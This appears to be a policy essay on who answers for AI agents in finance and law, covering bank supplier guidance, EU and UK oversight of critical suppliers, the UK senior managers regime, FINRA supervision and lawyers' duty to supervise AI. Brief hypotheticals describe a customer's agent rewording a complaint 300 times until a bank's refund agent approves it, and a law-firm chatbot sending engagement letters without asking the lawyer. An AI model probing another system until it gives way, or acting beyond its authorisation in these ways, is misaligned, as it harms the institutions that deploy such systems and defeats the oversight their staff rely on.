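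The agencies and the trade groups agree about the checklists but draw opposite conclusions. In May the groups asked the agencies to keep the detailed sections on due diligence, contracts and governance, because banks quote them to suppliers. Some banks feared that they would lose this leverage if the text became vaguer, and one participant at the roundtable cited the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the model guidance as the kind of change that could do damage. Four months later the agencies proposed to cut the lists. Detailed guidelines burden banks during examinations but help them negotiate with suppliers. When an AI supplier has few competitors, the help in negotiations probably outweighs the burden.

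None of the seven main changes that Morrison Foerster lists is specific to AI. The refund agent would come under the general principles, which fit it rather loosely. The agencies would replace the category of "critical activities" with "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship would be higher-risk if disrupting it could cause a more than trivial breach of the law, or if a disruption that could materially harm the bank's finances is reasonably likely. An outage might count if the agent also handled disputed card payments, because the bank has legal deadlines for investigating those. But an AI agent can also go wrong without any disruption, by running normally and answering politely while refusing the wrong people. Significant harm to customers was one of the old tests for a critical activity, but under the new definition it would not count unless it broke the law or hurt the bank.

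The agencies would have banks weigh the size and likelihood of any harm from a relationship, so a careful bank would still count such harm. But a less careful bank could call refunds a clerical task and leave the agent out of its inventory.

Under the proposal, banks could reduce the expense of checking suppliers by sharing the work through a consortium, or by relying more on auditors and standard-setting bodies. According to *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clark Hill, the FDIC is looking to create such a body to help certify that suppliers meet the federal guidance. More than 4,000 US banking organisations now have to manage these risks, and many send the same suppliers much the same questions. A single certifier would have more bargaining power than any one of them. However, a developer might not open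 its records to a certifier, and a model's certificate would need renewing whenever the model changed.

### Supervisors who go to the supplier

The other way to close the gap is for the supervisor to inspect the supplier directly. US agencies have had some power to do this since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. The law firm Hudson Cook reported in *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement* that the OCC reminded suppliers of this power when it asked small banks about their dealings with technology firms. The agencies can examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises.

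The Act refers to clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. A refund agent does clerical work, so an examiner could make a good argument for inspecting the software company. That argument is harder to make for the model's developer, which rents out the model for many purposes and may not know that a bank is using it. The trade groups raise this question of scope, along with a shortage of examiners and the difficulty of examining a large technology company under rules designed for banks. They do not recommend that the agencies rely on the Act now, but they point out that the agencies would have to deal with only a few cloud companies and a few model developers, and that the prospect of an examination might be enough to make suppliers more helpful.

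The agencies have already taken this approach with "core providers", the companies that rent many small banks their main account systems. On the day of the September proposal, the agencies also issued a statement on supervising these companies, which appears in OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' complaints that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Banks could make almost the same complaint about AI developers.

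The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) wrote this kind of oversight into law. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services and, for important functions, secure audit rights and an exit plan. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use these registers to identify the suppliers the whole industry depends on and designate them as critical. A lead overseer can then demand documents, inspect the company's premises and issue recommendations. This system depends on complete registers, and the US proposal would allow looser inventories.

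At the roundtable, some participants complained that DORA is too prescriptive, particularly about subcontractors. The complaint is understandable, since they would have to do the work. The US guidance gives little direction on subcontractors.

The authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. When a European bank rents a model through one of the listed cloud providers, the oversight therefore covers the company that supplies the computers but may not cover the company that trained the model.

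A designated company that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual sales, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. The overseer can't fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but it can publish the refusal, and national supervisors can eventually order banks to stop using the service.

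Britain's version is the critical third parties regime. Parliament created it in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators supervise the services those suppliers sell to financial firms. The regulators can make rules, require tests and incident reports, and as a last resort stop a supplier from providing the service. In January 2026, the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud providers.

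Designation would help much more with outages than with wrong refund decisions. Both regimes deal with resilience, meaning whether the service stays up, how secure it is and how quickly it recovers. An overseer could ask whether a developer tests its updates before release and warns customers in time, but would have little reason to ask whether the updated model turns down more customers who are owed money. Designation also does not amount to approval of the supplier, and the bank is still responsible for choosing it.

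These regimes do address a problem no single bank can manage, the dependence of many banks on the same few companies. A bank can keep a spare supplier, but it can't tell how many other banks plan to move to the same one on the same day. Only an authority that sees every bank's register can work that out. Experiments are needed to answer the separate question of whether banks that share a model also make the same mistakes at the same time.

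### When the customer brings the agent

So far the bank has chosen the AI, or at least the company that sold it, but customers can also bring their own. A customer tired of disputing fees can give a personal AI agent her bank password and tell it to read her statements, challenge every charge and move her spare cash to the account that pays the most interest.

The bank has no contract with the developer of that agent and may never learn who it is. It did no due diligence and has no right to an audit or to notice of an update. It may not even know that the agent exists, because an agent that logs in with the right password looks like the customer. The only stage the bank can still carry out is exit, by blocking the login.

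It isn't clear that the supplier rules apply to an AI agent that logs in for a bank's customers. The agencies at first excluded customer relationships from the 2023 guidance, then dropped the exclusion. A member of the FDIC's board objected that this left it unclear how far the guidance covers customers, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). He had ordinary customers in mind, but AI agents make the question a practical one, because an agent that logs in for 50,000 customers of one bank is as important to that bank as many suppliers on its inventory.

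A bank can reasonably want to keep out AI agents that act for its customers. It can't distinguish a helpful agent from a thief with a stolen password, and a customer's agent can test the bank's defences in ways that a customer wouldn't bother to. The agent could reword the same complaint 300 times until the bank's refund agent approves it. The bank tested its refund agent on complaints from people, who usually give up after two attempts.

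Blocking every agent also harms customers who rely on software because they can't easily use a banking app, and it protects the bank from losing customers who would otherwise find a better rate elsewhere. US law gives consumers a right to their account data in electronic form, and it defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Banks and technology firms have fought in court over whether a company that collects data for its users is such a representative. Even if it is, the right lets it read the account but not move money out of it.

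As a middle course, the bank could give agents separate access, with their own login, a spending limit and a log. The bank would then know which actions an agent took, and the customer could withdraw the agent's access without changing her password. The agent's developer would probably have to register and accept standard terms written by the bank, which would make the developer something like a supplier.

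For now, a customer who lets an AI agent make payments carries much of the risk. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, a bank must usually refund a transfer that the customer didn't authorise. This doesn't cover transfers by a person she gave her login to, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. If her agent misreads an invoice and pays $4,000 instead of $400, the bank will presumably argue that she gave the agent her login. She could reply that the exception refers to a person, and that an AI agent isn't one.

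## Named managers and supervised staff in finance

Rules about suppliers leave the bank responsible for its AI agent. British regulators can also hold an individual at the firm responsible, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold executives responsible for failures because so many committees shared each decision. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. It is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which deals with how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, which deals with the soundness of banks and insurers.

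People in certain senior roles, such as chief executive, head of risk or chief operations officer, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what they are responsible for. Below them are certified staff, such as investment advisers, who could do serious harm in their jobs. The firm itself must check every year that they are fit to do the work. Nearly everyone else must follow basic rules of conduct, such as acting with integrity and reasonable care.

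The FCA has no senior role specifically for AI. At a Treasury Committee hearing in October 2025, an MP asked whether it would create one (*Oral evidence*, 2025). David Geale, an FCA director, thought the existing roles were enough. He said the person "on the hook" might be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit that used the AI.

### Reasonable steps

The FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach. The FCA must prove all three. It can then publicly criticise the manager, impose a fine with no upper limit, restrict what the manager may do, or ban the manager from the industry. The firm may not pay the manager's fine.

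In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their money. A separate company in the same banking group ran the system. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The bank had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready, and Abarca had not done enough to make sure that somebody checked the basis for that assurance. A manager who launches an AI agent relying on the seller's test results is in a similar position.

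Geale told the Treasury Committee that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. The FCA had already acted against a firm in the high-cost loan market that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing, although he knew of no such action over AI.

That standard is demanding. At the same hearing Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, cited a survey in which only 34% of firms thought they fully understood the AI they used. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, put the share with partial understanding at 46%. This didn't alarm Hall, who thought the understanding a firm needs depends on the risk. A firm needs to understand a research assistant less well than a trading agent, and it needs nearly full understanding when the risk is serious. But he accepted that nobody fully understands what goes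 on inside these models. So for a risky use, a manager has to rely mostly on limits, tests and an off switch.

One of the MPs, Chris Coghlan, had heard something similar in 2007, when he was auditing a big investment bank's models for repackaged debt and "didn't have a clue" what was in them.

### An agent gives bad advice

Suppose a British investment firm puts an AI agent in its app to explain its funds to customers. The firm bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another developer's general-purpose model. In Britain a personal recommendation to buy an investment is regulated advice, but general information is not, so the firm has instructed the agent never to recommend anything. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, described this kind of safeguard to the MPs. If a customer brings up her own situation, the agent apologises and says it can't advise her.

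A customer tells the agent that she has £50,000 in savings and needs £30,000 of it next spring to pay off her mortgage. Forty messages later she asks where her money would do best, and the agent tells her to put all £50,000 into a fund that holds shares. She does, and by spring the fund has fallen 20%. After paying off the mortgage she has £10,000 left instead of £20,000.

The developer knew that its model sometimes loses track of instructions in long conversations, but not that an investment firm was using it. The software company tested the agent on several hundred questions, each in a new conversation, so it never saw the fault. The firm's compliance staff would have seen immediately that the advice was unsuitable, but none of them read it before the customer moved her money. The senior manager in charge of the app knew that the agent had passed its tests and that customers liked it.

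Several of them could also have stopped it. The developer could have improved the model, and the software company could have blocked the agent from naming a fund to anyone who had mentioned their own money. The firm could have required an employee to approve any large purchase that followed a chat. The senior manager could have switched the agent off at any time, but he had no reason to.

The burden of proof is on the FCA, but the manager would still want good records of what he allowed the agent to do, whether anyone tested it in long conversations, who rechecked it after each update, what reports reached him, and what he did when the complaints began. If the agent holds 20,000 conversations a month and makes this mistake in one of every 500, it misadvises 40 customers a month. The manager probably has a good answer if he suspended the agent the day after the first complaint, but probably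 not if he had nine complaints and was waiting for the software company to reply.

The regime can deal with a manager who ignores a warning, but it is much less useful when no warning reaches him. If a certified human adviser had told the customer to put her mortgage money into shares, the firm could have dismissed him, the FCA could have banned him, and other advisers would have heard about it. The manager might still have escaped punishment, because he had trained and checked the adviser properly, but the adviser would have been held responsible. Because the agent gave the advice, the firm may well have to compensate the customer, who can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but perhaps no individual has done anything a regulator could punish.

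### The American version

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires every firm under its Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the law. The firm must write down its procedures, assign each registered broker to a qualified supervisor, review trades and correspondence, and inspect its offices. Federal law protects a supervisor who followed the firm's sound procedures and had no reason to suspect a breach, even if the broker was cheating customers.

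Rule 3110 covers the activities of "associated persons", which FINRA defines as natural persons. If a broker copies an AI agent's recommendation into an email, she is responsible for it and her supervisor is responsible for supervising her, much as if she had taken the idea from a newspaper. If the agent talks to the customer directly, there is no broker to take the licensing exams or be assigned to a named supervisor, which are a large part of how human brokers are regulated. The firm must still recommend only what is in a retail customer's best interest and have a supervisory system for that part of its business.

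An AI agent is easier to supervise than a broker in one respect. The firm can keep every word the agent exchanges with customers and search all of it with software, whereas a broker can always make a call on his own phone. Since 2021 US regulators have fined financial firms billions of dollars for failing to keep business messages that staff sent through private apps.

FINRA told firms in June 2024 that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that an AI agent could act without human approval or exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that its many steps could be hard to trace afterwards. The report suggested, but did not require, that firms consider where to involve a person, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict the systems they can reach.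 These suggestions would help a firm design a better agent, but they don't settle which supervisor is responsible for an agent that works without a broker.

### Knowledge without control

Reed and colleagues trace cases like the mortgage customer's to how regulators assign responsibility. Regulators assume that the people they hold responsible know the risks of an activity and can control them. The paper draws on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has this knowledge and control at the same time. AI agents make risks harder to know, because their mistakes are hard to foresee, and harder to control, because they choose how to carry out a task. In the investment firm, only the developer knew about the weakness, and only the manager had the off switch.

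The same weakness affects how firms manage most risks, which is to identify the risk, install a safeguard, watch for failures and correct them. A firm can't design a good safeguard against something it hasn't foreseen. It may also find that the agent gave bad advice without learning why, so it can't be sure that its correction works. The regulator has a similar problem, because one agent's odd mistake is a poor guide to what the next firm's agent will do.

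Firms have an incentive not to monitor an agent closely, because the records can be used against them. This incentive grows when several regulators can use the records. According to Reed and colleagues, if monitoring required by the FCA revealed bias in a lending system, the same evidence could show breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

A senior manager has an incentive not to look for problems, but it is probably weaker than his firm's. Failing to look can itself be a failure to take reasonable steps, and he pays any fine himself. Regulators can also reward firms that look. For example, the UK's data protection regulator considers whether a firm reported its own breach. But a manager can't easily tell how much looking is enough.

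Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to banks, funded the research through a project at Queen Mary University of London. The argument that nobody could have foreseen what a product did might suit a supplier. But Reed and colleagues also recommend giving regulators authority over the suppliers of the firms they regulate, which Microsoft probably would not have wanted.

### Answering for the result

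Some regulators would say that none of this matters much, because their rules set the result a firm must achieve. If a customer got unsuitable advice, the firm failed, whether the advice came from a clerk, an algorithm or an AI agent. Data protection authorities have taken this view. Clearview AI automatically collected more than three billion facial images for a database, and authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece all treated the collecting as the company's own act.

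This approach is better for the customer. The firm chose the agent and profits from it, and it can absorb a £10,000 loss more easily than she can. This approach also gives the firm a reason to monitor the agent, since a firm that has to pay in any case will want to find the fault after four customers rather than 400.

In practice the rules are softer than this. According to Reed and colleagues, once a regulator publishes guidance, its enforcement policy often means that a firm which followed the guidance only has to put things right for the future. This amounts to something like a duty of due diligence, which is stricter than ordinary care but well short of a guarantee. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, depends on what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm. Obligations of this kind mostly bind the firm.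 A senior manager's own liability still depends on whether he took reasonable steps, so what he knew and could control matters again when the FCA wants to punish him as well as the firm.

### Parliament, the regulators and the Mills Review

MPs wanted the FCA to explain what counts as reasonable steps. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that put consumers and the financial system at risk. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance a senior manager needs before using it. The committee also recommended stress tests based on AI failures and urged the Treasury to designate critical AI suppliers.

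FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises their replies. The Treasury replied that existing rules oblige firms to manage the risks of AI. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles for managing models, which deliberately cover features of AI, whereas the US agencies left generative AI out of theirs. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The FCA cited its programmes for testing AI with firms and a 2024 paper on how its rules apply.

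The FCA had meanwhile asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to look further ahead. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, drew on 140 written submissions and sorted uses of AI by what is left for the human to do:

| Human's role | What the AI does | How the managers' regime copes, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Shares the work | Works well |
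| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the human watches | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and human control is difficult to prove |

The investment firm's agent was only meant to answer questions, but it ended up close to the bottom row because the customer acted on its recommendation with nobody from the firm in between. Mills still considers the regime sound, and no firm that responded wanted to change who is accountable. He also has a good argument for keeping it. Firms racing to adopt AI may come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager whose own career is at stake is less likely to do so.

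Firms asked for clarity about reasonable steps, and Mills recommended that the FCA provide it. He wants firms to keep testing AI after launch and to have controls that detect when a system exceeds its limits. He also wants the FCA to use AI in its own supervision to spot patterns across firms that no single firm would see. The FCA welcomed the review and defended its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the managers' regime. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, both would stay as they were, and a paper on good and poor practice was expected later in 2026.

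Guidance would also have a drawback. Mills expects it to make managers more confident about using autonomous AI, and if Reed and colleagues are right about enforcement, it would also make firms that follow it harder to punish. That may be acceptable if the guidance is demanding enough, for instance if it requires managers to test agents in long conversations and after every update. If it becomes a list of committees to set up, the manager will be able to show compliance even though the customer has lost her £10,000.

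None of this applies if the customer asks a general-purpose chatbot instead of an investment firm. In research for Mills, about 26% of UK adults trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only about 9% used traditional advice. Few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. The company behind the chatbot may not be carrying on a regulated activity, in which case the FCA has no senior manager to hold accountable. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months of his report, which gives it until early January 2027.

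## Lawyers' duty to supervise assistants

Like senior managers in British finance, American lawyers answer personally for the work of people below them. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, drafts the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template. State courts adopt the rules with their own changes, and a lawyer who breaks her state's version can lose her licence. Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers supervising everyone else, such as paralegals, secretaries and investigators.

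### From clerks to outside services

Suppose a company is sued and has to give the other side its internal documents. It can hold back the privileged ones, roughly those in which it asked its lawyers for advice. A paralegal at its law firm reads the documents and marks the privileged ones.

Under Rule 5.3, a firm's partners must make reasonable efforts to have training, instructions and other measures that keep an assistant's conduct in line with a lawyer's duties. The lawyer who directs the assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that her work meets the same standard. Neither the partners nor the lawyer must guarantee the result. If the assistant sends a privileged memo to the other side, the lawyer is responsible for her conduct under the rule only if he ordered it, knowingly approved it, or knew in time to limit the damage and did nothing. He may still have broken his own duty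 by training her badly, and the client may be able to sue the firm for negligence in any case. Rule 5.1 works in much the same way for junior lawyers, but they can also lose their own licences.

Firms then began to send this work to outside companies, some of them abroad. In 2008 the ABA's ethics committee advised lawyers who used these companies to check their references, security and hiring practices. In 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3 (Meyers and Adler, 2026, *Who supervises the system?*). New comments gave examples of outside help, such as a company that builds a document database and an internet service that stores client files. How closely a lawyer must check depends on factors such as the provider's reputation, the kind of service and the contract terms that protect client information.

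So lawyers were responsible for services run by software ten years before ChatGPT. But a storage service doesn't decide which documents are privileged.

### Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Summaries of the opinion differ on whether lawyers must supervise the AI itself, as they would a nonlawyer assistant, or the people who use it and the company that sells it.

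The text supports the second reading. Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, the committee told managers to set clear policies on the use of AI, and told supervisors to train lawyers and staff and make reasonable efforts to see that they meet their duties when they use it. It then repeated the advice on outsourcing and added that the same ideas apply to AI providers and their tools. The mention of tools probably explains the confusion, but references, hiring practices and contract remedies are things to check about a company. The committee put checking the AI's own work under Rule 1.1, which requires the lawyer herself to be competent.

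The choice of rule could affect who is to blame. Suppose an AI agent sorts the documents and misses a privileged memo, and nobody notices. If the agent counts as an assistant, the lawyer is responsible for its conduct under Rule 5.3 only if she knew about the mistake, so she would be judged on whether her general precautions were reasonable. If the agent is only a tool, she sorted the documents herself and would be judged on whether she did it competently. In practice, both questions probably lead to an argument about how much she should have checked. But treating the agent like a paralegal slightly favors the lawyer, because the mistake then counts as someone else's.

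### What each state supervises

Arkansas has gone furthest in treating AI as an assistant. In June 2025 the Supreme Court of Arkansas, in *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), proposed to update the title of Rule 5.3, but the text of the rule would still have referred to a "person". By December the court had replaced "person" with "nonlawyer assistance" and added a comment that this includes generative AI platforms. A supervising lawyer must therefore make reasonable efforts to ensure that the platform's "conduct" is compatible with her own obligations. The court kept the knowledge test, which is hard to apply to a system that doesn't report its own mistakes. It also added a paragraph to the preamble saying that the use of "non-human assistance" does not excuse or mitigate a violation. This stops a lawyer from blaming the AI for her own breach, but it doesn't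 settle when an AI error she didn't notice is a breach.

Colorado's Supreme Court took a more cautious route four weeks later. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), an article by three people involved in the drafting or the court's oversight of it, explains that the drafters wanted to avoid amending the rules each time the technology changed. The new text states that technology does not diminish lawyers' responsibilities and lists ten rules that AI can affect, including Rule 5.3, but it does not decide whether AI is an assistant. This text will probably stay current longer than a definition would, but it gives lawyers little guidance on what to do with a new AI agent.

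The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) discusses chatbots that talk to possible clients on a law firm's website. In one example, an AI agent is told to "engage a person to become a client" and might send out an engagement letter without asking the lawyer. In Oregon a person becomes a client if she reasonably believes she is one, so the lawyer could owe duties to somebody he has never heard of. He might even have to turn down the other side in her dispute because of what she told the chatbot.

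The Oregon bar mostly focused on supervising the company behind the chatbot, with the familiar checks on references, security and hiring. It also told lawyers to look into the other companies whose software the product relies on, which will be as hard for a small law firm as it is for a bank. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), on the Washington State Bar's blog, describes this as supervising the provider without treating the agent as an assistant. That description fits the main argument, but the Oregon bar later cited Rule 5.3 as a reason to have a lawyer approve the agent's own actions, so it did not keep the two entirely separate.

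The Oregon bar also advised lawyers to review everything the chatbot writes, although trained staff can do some of the reviewing. Most firms supervise a receptionist less closely. One reason for the closer review is that lawyers may not solicit people who are too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly. A receptionist might hear that a caller is in shock when a chatbot would miss it.

California most clearly separated supervising people who use AI from supervising the AI itself. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Rules 5.1 to 5.3 to the supervision of lawyers and staff who work with AI. A footnote treats supervising "technological agents" as part of the duty of competence, as the ABA had treated checking AI output. The more an AI system does alone, the more oversight the lawyer must provide, and she must reassess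 it as the developer updates the model. She must never let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself.

| Where | What the lawyer supervises | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, July 2024 | Staff who use AI, and its supplier; the lawyer checks the output as part of her own competence | Advice |
| Arkansas, December 2025 | The AI platform itself, as "nonlawyer assistance" | Court-adopted rule |
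| Colorado, January 2026 | Not specified; the lawyer stays accountable | Court-adopted text and comments |
| Oregon, February 2026 | Mainly the provider; a lawyer should also approve an agent's actions | Advice |
| California, May 2026 | Staff under the supervision rules, the AI under competence | Advice, with rule comments proposed |

The New York State Bar Association released its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. One guideline on supervision covers "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems", so it treats AI, like staff and vendors, as something to supervise. A separate guideline covers agentic AI and "systems authorized to act". *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article by the software vendor Captain Compliance, notes that the guidelines don't amend the state's rules.

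A firm with offices in several states has to work with all of these rules. In August a New York City Bar committee called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The rules differ less in practice than on paper, since every state expects the lawyer to check the work, though none has settled how much checking is required.

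### Checking 10,000 documents

In a variation on the earlier example of the company that has to hand over its documents, an AI agent does the paralegal's job and sorts 10,000 documents into privileged and not privileged. Checking them all at two minutes each would take a person 333 hours and cost about $50,000 at $150 an hour. The lawyer instead reads a random sample of 300, which takes ten hours and costs $1,500, and finds no mistakes.

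If the agent had sorted 1% of the documents wrongly, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But 1% of 10,000 documents is 100 mistakes. To be equally confident that there are fewer than ten, she would have to read about 2,600 documents without finding a mistake, which would take 86 hours.

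The sample is even less reliable than this suggests, because some documents matter more than others. If 200 of the 10,000 documents are privileged and the agent misses 20 of them, its overall error rate is only 0.2%, but it would give the other side one in ten of the client's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. A random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of containing none of those 20 documents, so the lawyer would more likely than not find no errors.

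She would do better to look where mistakes are likely. She could search the "not privileged" pile for the names of the company's lawyers and read everything that turns up. If the search found 600 documents, reading them would take 20 hours and probably catch most of the 20 mistakes. It would miss a memo pasted into an email without the lawyer's name. For documents like that, she could ask the court in advance for an order letting the client take back privileged documents sent by mistake, though the other side may have read them by then.

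Lawyers have checked samples of software's work for years. In 2012, a federal judge in New York approved the use of software to sort documents for a lawsuit, and lawyers on both sides have argued about sample sizes ever since. Human checking is not a reliable standard either. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a computer search that lawyers had used to find relevant documents in a lawsuit. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of them, but they had found about 20%.

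### Does checking cancel the benefit?

Document sorting is a fairly easy case, because each document has its own answer. It is harder to supervise an agent that a lawyer asks to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a reply. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) uses this example to argue that the rules can't work as written. If the lawyer checks only the finished reply, she may miss mistakes in the agent's earlier steps. If she retraces every step, she does the research herself and saves no time. Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers, but this is a real difficulty.

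He was criticising a draft comment to California's Rule 1.1, under which a lawyer would have had to "independently review, verify" any output used for a client. The drafting committee had already softened the comment. Under the version described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer would have to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of her use of AI, and the strict duty to verify would apply to the legal authorities she cites. The second comment period closed on 6 August, and the state's Supreme Court would still have to adopt the change. The practical guidance remains stricter, making lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which could mean all 10,000 documents if each label counts as an output.

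One reply to Stephens is that responsibility never depended on checking everything. Partners don't reread every document a paralegal has read, and Rule 5.3 doesn't require them to. They choose capable people, give clear instructions, look at some of the work and accept the consequences if it is wrong. The ABA committee accepted a version of this for AI in Opinion 512. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

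The reply is correct about the rules, but partners had reasons to trust the work they didn't read. A partner who has worked with a paralegal for three years knows which documents she finds difficult, and she will ask him when one puzzles her. If she marked a strange memo "not privileged", he can ask her why and generally believe the answer. An AI agent may sort the puzzling memo as confidently as the easy ones. Its track record also applies only to a particular version, so the lawyer should test it again after an update, a step the example in Opinion 512 leaves out.

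Omissions are the hardest mistakes to find. Anyone who looks up an invented case in the reply brief will discover that it doesn't exist. But if the agent found a real case that badly hurts the client, wrongly judged it irrelevant and dropped it, the finished brief would show no trace of it. Lawyers must tell the court about binding authority that they know is directly against them, but here only the agent has found the case. A junior lawyer who found it would probably have mentioned it, if only to protect herself.

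A lawyer can reduce this risk without redoing all the research. She can have the agent list the cases it rejected, with a reason for each, and read the list. She can also run two or three searches of her own on the points that would lose the case. This might take an hour instead of a day. These checks give her a reason to rely on the rest of the agent's work, though they don't satisfy the strict reading of the rules, which Stephens is right to call unworkable.

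Fee arrangements affect how much of this checking lawyers will do. The State Bar of California lets lawyers charge by the hour for reviewing AI output but also suggests flat fees for predictable work. The client pays for the 20 hours of targeted reading under an hourly fee, but the firm bears that cost under a flat fee, which gives it a reason to stop at the clean sample of 300.

### Sanctions for invented citations

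So far courts have mostly punished lawyers for citing cases that generative AI invented, complete with names, dates and quotations. This mistake is the easiest to find. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the filing without checking it. The filing cited six cases that did not exist, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

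The judge didn't need to decide whether ChatGPT was an assistant, because a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a Wyoming case in 2025, a judge imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who had used his firm's AI tool, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their signatures go on the document without reading it.

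Penalties have since grown. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after concluding that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring people. That September a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 fine over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. In April 2026 California's bar publicised three disciplinary matters over fabricated authorities, according to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026). That August a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 such inventions, or "hallucinations", and referred him to the bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

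There seems to be no official count of these sanctions. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed several hundred decisions by the end of 2025, and the total must be considerably higher now. Many involve people who represented themselves, and not all led to a penalty.

In 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a rule that makes the duty explicit. Lawyers and people without lawyers must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions (LaGrone 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a lawyer's signature now amounts to a statement that she has verified the authorities. The rule is sensible because it takes little time to follow. A brief with 30 citations takes about two and a half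 hours to check at five minutes each, and the opponent will probably look up the citations anyway.

The same approach would do little for the missed privileged memo or the dropped case, because a lawyer who can certify that 30 cases exist still can't honestly certify that an agent overlooked nothing. The number of sanctions is therefore useful evidence of careless citation but very weak evidence of how well lawyers supervise AI agents.

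### Florida's proposed limits on agents

The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

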